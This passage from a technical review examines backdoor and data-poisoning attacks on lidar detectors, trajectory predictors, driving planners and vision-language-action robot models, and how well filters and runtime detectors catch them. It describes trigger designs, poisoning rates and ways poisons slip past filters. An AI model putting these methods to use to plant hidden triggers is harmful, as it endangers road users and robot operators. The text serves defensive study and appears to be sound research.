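The optimised ball made the detector miss the person 99% of the time, and the random ball did so 100% of the time. The optimised ball was better at making the detector report a car instead. The main comparison doesn't include an unpoisoned detector tested with the same ball. A thousand extra points on top of a pedestrian might confuse any detector, and Parsons and Li had designed these points to resemble a car. Part of the 73% may therefore not come from the poisoned training data. Poisoning did have some effect, because the success rate rose with the number of poisoned scans until they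 made up about 5% to 10% of the data.

Other details make the result uncertain. It comes from a single training run, and it counts predicted cars even if the detector's confidence was only 0.1. Accuracy on clean scans fell by 6.1 points in the poisoned detector and by 7.7 in the control. Parsons and Li attribute the drops to the extra training rather than the poisons, but they didn't check this by giving a clean detector the same extra training.

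The attack was also less effective against another detector, SECOND, even with 10% of the scans poisoned and a looser definition of success. The optimised ball produced a false car 47.5% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the random one. The optimised ball did better only when Parsons and Li required a confidence of at least 0.5 (25.5% compared with 8.0%).

They haven't built the object or recorded it with a real sensor. They argue that reflectors on a thin dark frame could produce similar points, and that a pedestrian could carry the object. But the software put a ball about two metres wide at the centre of another object's bounding box. On a real car, the bodywork would hide much of that ball from the laser.

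### Would filters miss the extra points?

Parsons and Li tested no defences, but they give several reasons to expect filters to work poorly. One is that the labels are correct, which rules out checks for wrong labels and, as the image experiments showed, makes filters based on a network's activations less reliable.

Another reason is that the ball is small relative to the scene. A driving scan has on the order of 100,000 points, so 1,000 extra points add only about 1% and might hardly change a representation of the whole scan. Parsons and Li say that the same dilution would affect a representation of a single object, but this is less convincing because a distant car may return only a few dozen points, and the ball would then supply most of the points in the car's box.

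The small number of poisons is a stronger reason for doubt. If each scan showed four cars, the 16 poisoned cars would make up about 0.12% of the class. Spectral signatures would then be guaranteed to separate them from the clean cars only if the two groups were about 70 standard deviations apart. The ball also adds evidence for "car" to something that is already a car, so the poisoned cars might end up close to the centre of their class, where they would be harder to find.

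Parsons and Li also point out that detectors have no agreed score for each training example, because the number of boxes varies. A developer could score each labelled box and delete any scan that contains a high-scoring one, but this would remove many clean scans. Suppose 1% of clean boxes score above the threshold. The chance of deleting a clean scan with 20 boxes is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

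Averaging the scores has the opposite problem. If 19 boxes score 1 and the poisoned box scores 9, the average is only 1.4, so the scan hardly stands out.

A better option might be to keep the scan but exclude the suspicious box and the area around it from the loss, so that the detector doesn't learn to treat the car as background. The lack of a standard score therefore makes filtering harder in practice, but it doesn't mean that filtering can't work.

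A developer could also look for the trigger directly. The proposed reflectors would return so much light that the sensor records its maximum brightness. Parsons and Li object that road signs do this throughout KITTI, so a simple brightness threshold would flag too many clean scans. This is a good argument against searching whole scans, but a developer could search only inside the cars' bounding boxes, which would exclude most signs. Number plates and reflectors on ordinary vehicles could still cause false alarms, and Parsons and Li didn't measure how often they would.

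The brightness argument also applies more to the proposed object than to the poisons tested. The inserted points were given random brightness values between half and full, and those values were left unchanged. A filter tuned to maximum brightness might therefore miss these poisons but catch real reflectors. A search for repeated shapes might catch the inserted points, because all 16 scans contain nearly the same ball, but real recordings would vary more.

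The few existing defences for point clouds don't solve the problem. Parsons and Li describe two, CloudFort and PointCRT, which expect a cloud containing a single object with a single class. They also consider cleaning each scan while the car is driving, by removing outliers or thinning out the points. This could remove part of the ball, but distant pedestrians and cyclists return so few points that the detector might then miss them.

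### Predicting where other vehicles will go

A self-driving car must also predict the paths of the vehicles around it. Models for this task usually use positions and a map instead of images. Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, planted backdoors in such a model using nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They edited the recorded paths to add a trigger, a braking manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle, and to teach the model to respond by falsely predicting that another vehicle would brake or turn right.

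The model learned the association when 5% of the training scenes were altered. The trigger then raised the average distance between the predicted and true paths from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres for the braking response and 4.6 metres for the turn. Common patterns made poor triggers. When the trigger was a vehicle in a certain position, the model learned it poorly from 10% poisoned data, probably because many genuine scenes had a vehicle there without the planted response.

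Messaoud and colleagues tested three defences. The simplest checked for paths that left the road. About 5% of paths did in clean data, compared with 9% when a tenth of the scenes contained the planted turn. The check didn't detect the planted braking, because a vehicle that brakes stays on the road.

Another defence hid parts of the data during training. Messaoud and colleagues concluded that this doesn't solve the problem, but hiding each surrounding vehicle with a probability of 75% came fairly close when 10% of the scenes were poisoned. The model was then only about a metre closer to the planted response than a clean model was, and its average error on clean data rose by only about 10 centimetres. With 30% of the scenes poisoned, it learned the planted response much better. Unlike a filter, this method keeps every scene, including rare ones.

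The remaining defence combined clustering with human review. It grouped the paths with k-means, and a person then inspected a few from each group. If a share $q$ of a group is poisoned, the number of samples $m$ needed for a 99% chance of seeing at least one poison satisfies

$$(1-q)^m \leq 0.01$$

When half of a group is poisoned, seven samples are enough. Messaoud and colleagues calculated that a reviewer would need to inspect fewer than 200 of 9,041 scenes in total, even with only 5% poisoned.

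That is less impressive than it sounds, because by the same formula a reviewer picking scenes at random would need only 90. Clustering could help more when poisons are rare. With 100 staged clips in a million, random review would take about 46,000 samples. If clustering put all 100 in one group of 1,000, the reviewer would need only 44 samples from that group, but would also have to inspect the other groups.

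The calculation assumes that a reviewer recognises a poison on sight, which is plausible for an edited path that doesn't fit the scene. But Messaoud and colleagues note that an attacker could record their own driving instead. The vehicles would then really have braked or turned, so the poison would pass both the review and the road check.

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, bent the lanes on the map to fit their edited paths, so that the paths looked plausible. With 5% of the training data poisoned, they tested a defence that limits unusually large gradients and adds noise to them. They counted an attack as successful if the prediction was at least a metre worse than a clean model's. The defence reduced the attack success rate from 91.1% to 88.5% in one model and from 78.6% to 74.0% in another.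 Someone who only stages a scene can't redraw the developer's map, so this test gives little information about how the defence would handle staged scenes.

### Models that plan the drive

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used a coordinated manoeuvre by other cars in a simulator, such as two cars overtaking at once, as the backdoor trigger. The paper also examined existing defences. However, its attacker changed the recorded actions and rewards, and a filter might detect those changes but be unable to detect a staged manoeuvre alone.

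At first, a single overtaking car could also set off the backdoor. Chen, Feng and colleagues corrected this by adding examples of similar manoeuvres followed by normal driving. Without that correction, ordinary testing might reveal the backdoor, as it might have revealed the bandana backdoor in the face experiments.

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a world model, which predicts the next few frames of video. A separate module uses the world model's internal representation to plan the car's path. They inserted a delivery rider into four frames but kept the real frames that followed, in which the road was clear. With 5% of the training sequences poisoned, the model predicted a clear road in 92.5% of tests that showed the rider. In 86.2% of these tests, the model made this error and the planning module also failed to slow down or stop.

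The later frames are genuine, but the sequence as a whole isn't, because the rider suddenly vanishes. A check that follows objects from frame to frame might detect this even if the trigger is unknown. It wouldn't detect a staged recording in which a real rider turned off the road.

### Which filters researchers have measured

Researchers have tested activation clustering, spectral signatures, low-loss removal and BaDLoss on cropped images of road signs, with mixed results. *Stop-and-Go* also tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on data for a vehicle controller, and neither worked. For predicted paths, Messaoud and colleagues tested the road check and calculated how much review their clustering method would need.

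There is less evidence for full camera images and lidar scans. Han and colleagues tested methods that repair a network and clean its images, but no filter that removes training examples. For lidar detectors, the case against spectral signatures, activation clustering and anti-backdoor learning rests on arguments by Parsons and Li. Nobody has reported running a filter on the billboard data, although that experiment would need only a simulator and would directly test filtering on staged scenes with correct labels.

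## Experiments on robot demonstrations

The billboard attacker controlled only what the car recorded, but someone who supplies robot demonstrations also controls the movements that the robot learns to copy. If the written instruction is to pick up a bowl and the operator picks up a cup, the movements that serve as the label still match the recording, so the developer has to ask whether anyone wanted the behaviour.

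Demonstrations also avoid the main obstacle to clean-label attacks with photographs. Correctly labelled photographs of people wearing sunglasses mostly failed to plant a backdoor because the network could already predict the name from the face. But a robot model can't predict from the word "bowl" that the operator will reach for a cup.

Suppose the model predicts that the gripper will move 10 cm left, towards the bowl, but the operator moves it 10 cm right, towards the cup. If the loss is half the squared error, the size of its gradient with respect to the prediction is the difference between the two movements, 20 cm. A normal demonstration that the model predicts to within 0.5 cm gives a gradient at least 40 times smaller. A clean-label demonstration can therefore train the model on the trigger about as strongly as a false label would, but the same large error might help a filter find the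 demonstration.

Most of the experiments use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, a written instruction and usually the robot's joint positions into movements. In most of the experiments, the attacker also edited the recordings or controlled the training, so they are only partly comparable to an attack by an operator who misbehaves in front of the camera.

### A frozen picture and an odd word

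The poisons that Bühler and Schutera made for smolVLA would be the easiest to spot. A low-cost robot arm had to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. The researchers trained one model on 320 normal demonstrations, a second with one poison added, and a third with three. Poisons made up at most 0.9% of the training data. To make a poison, they froze the first frame of a normal demonstration for its full 15 seconds, put the word "!Imperio" before the instruction, and replaced every movement with a command to hold one fixed pose.

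Without the word, all three models succeeded about 50% of the time. With it, the model trained on one poison succeeded 6.7% of the time, and the model trained on three never succeeded. The unpoisoned model also did worse with the word, succeeding 27.8% of the time, so the strange wording alone explains nearly half of the fall. It doesn't explain why the model trained on three poisons moved the arm to the planted pose.

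Bühler and Schutera didn't test any defences, but someone inspecting the poisoned data would see a still picture, an unfamiliar word and a command that never changes. These poisons aren't clean-label, because no robot arm performed the recorded action.

The researchers also estimated how many poisoned demonstrations the attack would need in a larger collection. The community collection they describe had 481 datasets and 22,900 demonstrations, so poisoning 1% of it would take about 230 demonstrations, or roughly five average datasets. They don't know whether a larger collection would need that many.

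### A dropped screw

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, used less conspicuous poisons on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm. The robots' tasks were to sort screws by colour or move items from a table onto a tray. The triggers were common workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view. In five demonstrations, or 10% of the set, the researchers added the trigger and changed part of the movement so that the robot dropped an item while lifting it.

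Without the trigger, the poisoned robots completed the task in 8 to 10 out of 10 trials, depending on the arm and the task, but with it they dropped the item in 8 to 10 out of 10. The drop broke no limit on speed, force or joint position, so a conventional safety system would not have stopped it.

An inspector would see an operator drop a screw, which also happens by accident. A developer who discards failed demonstrations would remove all five poisons, but one who keeps some failures to teach the robot to recover might not.

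Further training on clean demonstrations did little to remove the backdoor. The robot still dropped the screw in three or four out of five triggered trials and never completed the task.

### The wrong object, handled well

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoned demonstrations in which the robot performs the task competently but on the wrong object. The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a large open robot model, on simulated table-top tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers replaced five of the 500 demonstrations with ones in which the instruction still named the bowl but the robot put a cup on the plate. They kept only replacements in which the cup reached the plate and the recorded movements worked again when replayed.

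When no cup was present, the poisoned model completed the instructed task in 95.2% of trials, compared with a published figure of 97.6% for a clean model. When a cup was present, the poisoned model put it on the plate in 86.4% of trials.

Five demonstrations couldn't have achieved this alone. The attackers also controlled training, tuned the cup's appearance to the model, and trained separate parameters on the clean and poisoned data before merging them. Huang and colleagues also tested two earlier attacks that just mix poisons into the training data, though one also adds a phrase to the instruction. With the same 1% of the data poisoned, models trained this way put the cup on the plate in 7.6% and 14.8% of trials.

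But the simpler attacks did make the robot fail its instructed task in 93.6% and 87.4% of triggered trials, compared with 5.6% for a clean model shown the trigger. The robot nearly always reached for the cup but often failed to set it down properly. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail therefore needs much less control than one who wants it to finish a different task. The simpler attacks also lowered the robot's success rate without the trigger to 86.2% and 91.6%, which a developer might notice in ordinary tests.

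Huang and colleagues repeated their attack on a real robot arm, adding two poisoned demonstrations for every 200 clean ones in each of four tasks. With a blue cup present, the robot put it on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed the instructed task in 72. Without the cup, the robot still failed in 32 of 80 trials, so the backdoor may not have caused all 72 failures.

They also tried to weaken the simulated backdoor by training further on clean data and by blurring or compressing the camera images. The attack success rate fell from 86.4% to between 72.6% and 77.4%, and success on clean trials fell too.

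In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also taught robots to carry out a different task when an object and a phrase appeared together. With 4% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attack worked in 75%, 52% and 48% of simulated trials on three models, and in 50% of trials on a real arm. An inspector could notice both the phrase "\*magic\*" in the instruction and the wrong task.

### An unusual starting pose

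In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a slightly unusual starting pose of the arm as the trigger, rather than an object or word visible in the scene. They tested five models, including smolVLA and OpenVLA, on five real tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Each task had 100 demonstrations, 10% of them poisoned.

The poisoned models succeeded in 79% to 97% of trials from the normal pose and failed in 90% to 98% from the trigger pose. The main results don't include an unpoisoned model's failure rate from the trigger pose, so some of these failures could be due to the unfamiliar start rather than the backdoor.

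Guo and colleagues made the poisons by reversing the sign of every recorded movement, so that "left" became "right". An inspector who only watched the video could miss this, but replaying the movements would send the arm the wrong way. These poisons aren't clean-label either, because nobody performed the reversed movements. An operator could instead start from the unusual pose and actually do the task badly, but they didn't test that.

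None of the three defences tested worked. Removing up to 10% of the network's neurons left the attack success rate above 90%, and compressing the camera images to half quality left it at 86%. Semantic Shield, which directs a model's attention to meaningful parts of an image, lowered the average success rate from 90.0% to 89.7%. The trigger is in the joint readings, so cleaning the images can't remove it.

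In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) added words that turn such a backdoor on or off. With 20% of the demonstrations poisoned, a detector that looks for outlying actions caught the original starting-pose attack 96% to 98% of the time, but it caught two of the new attacks only 1% to 18% of the time. A test for changes in the overall distribution of actions still detected both of those new attacks.

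### Simple checks on the recordings

The table shows which routine checks would probably find these poisons. Its entries are inferences from the poisons' designs, because none of the studies ran the checks as a defence.

| Check | Frozen picture | Dropped screw | Cup instead of bowl | Reversed movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video show the instructed task succeeding? | Would catch | Would catch | Would catch | Would miss |
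| Do the replayed movements match the video? | Would catch | Would miss if an operator really dropped it | Would miss | Would catch |
| Are the movements smooth? | Would miss | Would probably miss | Would miss | Would miss |

Every poison in the table fails at least one of the first two checks. A developer could do the replay check with little computation by comparing each command with the joint positions recorded just after it. For the other check, software could track which object moved and where it ended up, then compare both with the instruction.

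The cup demonstrations all succeeded at putting a cup on a plate, so they would pass a test that only checks whether the robot placed something neatly. A test based on the instruction would reject them because the bowl never reaches the plate. It would also accept some unusual but genuine demonstrations, such as one where the operator moves a cup out of the way before picking up the bowl. The first movement is the same as the attacker's, but the bowl still ends up on the plate.

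The check is harder to apply when the instruction is vague, such as "tidy the table", because putting away either object could be right. An attacker could also complete the instructed task but do it in a slightly unsafe way when the trigger is present. None of these studies tried this attack, which would pass the first two checks in the table. It might be weaker, because the model could predict most of the movement from the task. Exaggerating the unsafe part would make it easier to learn but also easier for an inspector to see.

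Searching for near-duplicates should find the three smolVLA poisons, which contain exactly the same commands. It would probably help less with the five demonstrations with the cup, because normal demonstrations of one task also look alike. Grouping the demonstrations by contributor could be more useful there if one person had recorded all five.

### Has anyone run the training-data filters?

Two searches of the research literature, neither exhaustive, found no study that ran spectral signatures, a loss-based filter or an influence-based filter on poisoned robot demonstrations. Researchers testing influence-based curation, such as Lee and colleagues, looked for failed or clumsy demonstrations instead of planted ones.

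*ATAAT* (2026) reports the closest test of activation clustering, which it adapted to a robot model's representations. The attack still succeeded 27.1% of the time, and clustering wrongly flagged 18.4% of the benign cases. The researchers attribute the errors to the natural variety of robot movements and call the method impractical for stable control. That wording suggests that they used it on a running robot, in which case the result is weak evidence about how well it would clean a training set.

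A high-loss filter might work on Huang and colleagues' poisons. A model that can already do the tasks would predict that the robot goes to the bowl, so the loss should rise as soon as the gripper heads for the cup. The developer would have to measure the loss before the model learned the poisons. The dropped screw would be harder to detect, because most of the demonstration is normal and averaging the loss over all its steps could hide a high loss at the moment of the drop.

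Spectral signatures would have very few poisons to work with. Huang and colleagues took their five from five different tasks, so if the 500 demonstrations covered ten tasks equally, each affected task had one poison among 50 demonstrations, or 2%. In the earlier lorry example, where ordinary variation had a variance of 1.5, poisons making up 2% of the data would have to be more than five standard deviations from the clean examples before the filter chose the right direction.

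As with other data, influence-based filters need a test that includes the trigger. Certificates that count whole trajectories suit this kind of attack, but a set of 50 demonstrations is too small to split among many models.

### Detectors that watch the running robot

Most of the defences researchers have tested on robot backdoors act after training. They can interfere when the robot meets a rare situation, though by then it is too late to delete the rare demonstrations it was trained on. Several search for a suspicious part of the camera image and paint over it before the image reaches the model.

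Zhang and colleagues' filter for their industrial arms leaves the objects needed for the task untouched and searches the rest of the workspace. If the model's attention to something there is unusually high, the filter removes it from the image. In five trials with the trigger, the robot completed the sorting task every time. The paper also reports one successful attack in five trials, so the two counts probably come from different runs or use overlapping definitions. Running on a small onboard computer, the filter slowed the robot slightly, from 32 task cycles in ten minutes to 29.

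Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate. They acknowledge that the filter doesn't check objects the robot has to handle, so an attacker could put the trigger on one of them.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, introduce a similar defence called Bera. It looks for image patches that have unusual activations and attract attention in the network's later layers, then reconstructs the image without them. The researchers tested two models on four real tasks, poisoning 30% of the demonstrations with a checkerboard trigger that filled a tenth of the camera's view. Bera cut the attack success rate from at least 90% to between 3% and 13%. Success on clean trials fell by at most 3.4 percentage points, which suggests Bera did little harm to normal scenes, but the researchers report no separate false-alarm rate.

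A large checkerboard is easy to detect. Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. A staged object would probably be more like the bottle cap.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) first records how the model's uncertainty normally changes from layer to layer during clean runs. If a new image produces an abnormal pattern, TrustVLA covers small areas of the image one at a time to find the cause. When covering an area makes the pattern normal again, it fills in that area using the surrounding image.

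In simulation, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 runs with a trigger for one attack and all 2,000 for another. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack. On a real robot, the trigger reduced success to one of 30 trials on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the robot succeeded in 15 trials on one task and 24 on the other, close to the 17 and 28 it managed without a trigger.

These attacks used compact visual triggers, and the clean calibration runs came from the same environment as the tests. Fu and colleagues don't claim that TrustVLA would work against triggers that are part of the task or aren't visual, or in scenes very different from those in the calibration runs.

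### Unfamiliar but legitimate tasks

A robot will be given tasks that weren't in its detector's training data, so the detector has to distinguish a new task from an attack. *TMT* (2026) tests this by fitting detectors on clean runs of three simulated tasks and running them on other tasks. The paper's own detector, also called TMT, learns what the model's inputs normally look like and how the model's activations normally change between layers. It raises an alarm if either is abnormal.

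The experiments compared TMT with ten other methods. The table shows three of them, including DUP-MS, which uses spectral statistics but examines live inputs instead of training data. FIPER was designed to predict robot failures. Each cell gives the share of triggered runs detected, then the share of clean runs that caused a false alarm.

| Detector | White patch | Physical box | Word and red dot |
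|---|---|---|---|
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| DUP-MS | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |

The physical box trigger most closely resembles a staged scene. It sends the robot to a different goal through normal-looking movements, so a detector that looks for clumsy or broken behaviour may miss the attack. TrustVLA raised more false alarms on clean runs than correct alarms on triggered ones.

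Some detectors had useful scores but bad thresholds. STRIP, which blends images to look for a strong trigger, had an AUROC of 0.94 for the box, so it usually scored triggered runs as more suspicious than clean ones. But at the threshold set on the familiar tasks, it caught only 4% of the triggered runs.

TMT worked much better when the researchers fitted it on clean runs from all the tasks. It then detected 95.4% of the runs with the box and raised false alarms on 0.6% of clean runs. In the same setting, DUP-MS detected 99.2% of the runs with the box but raised false alarms on 62.8% of clean runs.

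TMT detected every triggered run on a real robot arm without a false alarm, using two tasks for fitting and two for testing. RND, a much simpler anomaly detector that used only the robot's joint readings, did the same. DUP-MS also detected every attack but rejected two thirds of the clean runs. These tests had only 30 runs per task.

TMT's lead calls for caution for two reasons. The researchers call the comparison post hoc, so they may have made some choices after seeing results. TMT also chooses which layers to monitor after it has detected one attack on a familiar task. Without the part that depends on this choice, it detected only 15.2% of attacks that used the word and red dot on unfamiliar tasks. TMT might therefore give much less protection to a robot that first encounters the trigger during a new task.

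A false-alarm rate of 8.6% is also a serious problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 contains the box. In 10,000 runs, TMT would raise about 8 correct alarms and about 860 false ones. If each alarm stopped the robot, the robot would often stop during legitimate work that was new to it.

The recordings that triggered the alarms could still help the developer look for poisons. If several recordings show the same box, the developer can search the training data for demonstrations that contain it and check whether the operator followed the instruction.

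Once the trigger is known, the developer may be able to repair the model without deleting any demonstrations. *TMT* ran a backdoored model on scenes without the trigger, then trained a copy to make the same movements whether or not the trigger was present. Success on triggered runs rose from almost zero to 92–96% for the three attacks, while success on clean runs changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

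## What filtering costs in coverage of rare real cases

A developer who doesn't know the trigger may have to delete whatever a filter flags, including genuine examples, while one who knows it may be able to repair the model without deleting any data. Losing genuine examples is a particular problem in driving and robotics, because filters tend to flag the same unusual examples that developers work hard to collect.

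### How developers collect rare cases

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of 4,021 unusual driving clips. Waymo searched driving logs using hand-written rules and AI models that interpret images. The categories include construction zones, cut-ins by other vehicles, special vehicles and "foreign object debris" (rare objects such as animals or furniture). In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the miles driven.

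A tyre that an attacker put in the road would fit the debris category. The reviewers would probably keep the clip, because their job was to decide whether a scene was unusual, not whether someone had staged it.

Another Waymo method looks for rare objects within a single class, such as oddly shaped lorries among everything labelled "vehicle". Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, describe these steps:

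1. Train a 3D object detector on the data that people have already labelled.
2. Run it on the unlabelled data too, and collect its internal features for every object it finds.
3. Compress the features and rescale them so that each has a variance of 1.
4. Train a second network to estimate the probability density at each object's features, which is low if few other objects have similar features.
5. Send the objects with the lowest density to human labellers, and let software label the rest.
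6. Retrain the detector on all the labels.

The rareness score of an object with features $x$ is

$$r = -\log p(x)$$

The second network is a normalising flow. It learns a reversible mapping $z = f(x)$ that turns the features into a standard Gaussian distribution, for which the density is easy to calculate. The density of the original features then follows from

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{df}{dx}\right|$$

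where the last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or compresses the space around $x$.

Jiang and colleagues started with labels for 10% of Waymo's open dataset, then selected 1,268 more objects to label for their rareness, about 3% of the remainder. Vehicles more than seven metres long made up 30.6% of the objects chosen by rareness, compared with 2.6% of those chosen at random. The best version of the method also skipped distant objects and those with few laser points. It raised average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) on large vehicles from 0.44 to 0.57, close to the 0.60 achieved by a detector trained on human labels for the whole dataset. A filter that deleted these rare objects could undo much of that gain.

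Choosing the objects the detector got most wrong didn't help. Many were hard for reasons that more data can't fix, such as being mostly hidden from view. A filter that deletes high-loss examples would therefore remove rare objects the developer needs along with ambiguous ones the developer can spare.

### Using the same score to keep or delete

The rareness score is closely related to the one that SPECTRE, one of the poison filters described earlier, uses to find suspicious examples. If the rescaled features followed a Gaussian distribution, the rareness score would be

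$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

which depends only on the distance from the average. SPECTRE rescales its representations in nearly the same way, and distance from the average is one part of its score. Suppose a lorry is average in every feature except one, where it is three standard deviations from the average. Its rareness score is 4.5 higher than a completely average lorry's. In Waymo's method this makes people more likely to label the lorry, while in SPECTRE it makes the filter more likely to delete it.

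Unlike a normalising flow's rareness score, SPECTRE's score also depends on finding a direction that many suspicious examples share. A flow can learn that a hundred near-identical recordings form a dense group, and it would then give them a low rareness score.

Jiang and colleagues describe rare objects as "in-category, out-of-distribution", a description that would also fit many staged scenes. The highest-scoring objects in their data included flatbed trailers, a loading ramp and a motorcycle under a trailer, but also a few labelling mistakes. The score alone couldn't separate the mistakes from the valid objects.

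*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) describes EPIC, a filter that deletes isolated examples. EPIC groups the examples in each class by the gradients they produce during training. It repeatedly chooses a set of central examples, assigns every other example to the nearest one, and deletes any central example that has no others assigned to it.

EPIC worked well against poisons with computed noise and reduced accuracy only slightly. Each effective poison started from a different image, so its gradient differed from those of the other poisons and of its own class. But like the nearest-neighbour filter described earlier, EPIC would probably keep a hundred recordings of one staged corner and might delete a real one-off accident.

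Training on rare examples can even make an anomaly detector less accurate. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Meissen, Getzner and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on normal images to give unfamiliar ones high scores. On chest X-rays, a detector trained on 25 hand-picked typical images had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for one trained on all the normal images. The researchers suggest that unusual normal images, such as those with implants or tubes, distort the boundary between normal and abnormal. They argue that a detector should flag such images because they need special attention. That makes sense if a doctor then looks at the X-ray, but a filter that deletes flagged images would remove these rare real cases from the data.

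### A selection rule that picks more poisons

A developer with a limited labelling budget can use active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. One common rule picks the images with the highest entropy:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.10 if the model is 98% sure and 0.69 if it is evenly split.

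Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested whether an attacker could exploit such rules. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, then gave it a pool of blurred or otherwise corrupted images that it misclassified. Over ten rounds, a selection rule chose 10% of the pool for labelling and further training. Poisoned images made up 0.5% of the pool, and all had a faint wave pattern and correct labels.

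In some runs, the researchers also tuned properties of the poisons such as noise, blur and brightness to make the model less certain. The table compares four selection rules. "Margin" picks images whose two most likely classes are nearly tied, and "least confidence" picks those whose most likely class has the lowest probability.

| Selection rule | Untuned poisons selected | Tuned poisons selected | Attack success, untuned | Attack success, tuned |
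|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |

With tuned poisons and the entropy rule, poisons made up about 4.5% of the selected images, nine times their share of the pool.

Even the untuned poisons had an advantage, because the attacker started from images the model was already unsure about. The effect also varied between datasets. With a different clean-label trigger and no tuning, the entropy rule selected 85% of the poisons among photographs of house numbers but only 2% among pictures of clothing, where random selection selected 13%.

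Tuning the poisons and choosing uncertain images both require access to the model. When Zhi and colleagues tried their poisons on models the attacker hadn't seen, the rules selected them about as often as random choice did. Someone staging a scene would usually have no access to the model and little control over the recording, but they may not need either if they know what kind of scene the developer wants. For example, if a developer publishes a list of wanted scenes that includes furniture in the road, an attacker can put a sofa in the road.

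Zhi and colleagues suggest combining several selection rules, choosing among them at random, or checking the selected images for anomalies. They didn't test these defences. An anomaly check could also reject the rare cases the developer was looking for.

### When rare events look like errors

Researchers knew about this problem long before they studied backdoors. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, Brodley and Friedl (2011) warned that an exception to a general rule can look like a labelling mistake. Their filter trains three simple classifiers on most of the data and uses them to check the labels of the rest. The majority version deletes an example if at least two classifiers disagree with its label, while the consensus version deletes it only if all three do.

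One of their datasets recorded the weather on 3,833 days in a region of Australia, along with the severity of any bush fire. The table shows what the majority filter did to the training data before the researchers added any false labels.

| Kind of day | Before filtering | After filtering | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 2,481 | 2,096 | 16% |
| Fire | 972 | 49 | 95% |

People had to judge severity, so some of the ratings may have been wrong. But Brodley and Friedl thought it highly unlikely that anyone had recorded a fire on a day without one.

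Filtering still raised a decision tree's accuracy from 62.0% to 70.6%, because about 70% of the days had no fire. A classifier that always predicted "no fire" would have done about as well. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore conclude that a filter helped when it had removed almost every example of the event the classifier was meant to detect.

The consensus filter deletes less good data than the majority filter but misses more false labels. On satellite data with false labels at the lowest rate tested, the majority filter deleted 16% of the correctly labelled examples and missed 5% of the false labels. The consensus filter deleted 6% and missed 14%. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when they are scarce. A vehicle fleet has plenty of data overall but may have only 20 clips of a school bus with its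 stop arm extended, so a developer might need to choose the filter separately for each kind of scene.

### A defence that rejects an honest contributor

Some defences reject everything from a contributor whose data seem unusual. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) tested this in federated learning, where each participant trains a copy of a shared model on their own data and sends the trained copy to a server, which combines the copies. The server can't inspect the data, so defences compare the models instead. One defence, Krum, uses only the model closest to the others.

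In one experiment, 90 participants split CIFAR-10 evenly. The attacker also had photographs of Southwest Airlines planes mislabeled as "truck". An honest participant had 588 extra, correctly labeled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Each share of CIFAR-10 was about 560 images, so the WOW planes made up roughly half of the honest participant's data.

The attack ran for 50 rounds. Krum kept out the attacker's model, but it also rejected the honest participant's model for being too different from the rest. The shared model then did poorly on WOW planes. Without Krum, the shared model did better on those planes but also learned the backdoor.

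Krum uses only one model per round, so it ignores most honest participants each time. This does little harm when their data are similar. But only one participant had photographs of WOW planes, so no other participant could stand in for it.

In another experiment, ten honest participants held correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and Krum never chose any of their models. Multi-Krum, a version that uses several models in each round, sometimes chose their models, but only when more than one of these participants took part in the same round.

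Krum can also fail to stop an attacker who controls how their copy of the model is trained, not just its data. They could keep the copy close enough to the shared model for Krum to accept it.

These experiments used false labels and compared whole models, so they don't show how many rare clips a data filter would delete. They are more relevant to a robotics developer who rejects contributors whose demonstrations look unusual. That developer could discard every demonstration from an honest contributor with an unusual kitchen, including some that nobody else can supply.

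### Kneeling workers and a misleading audit

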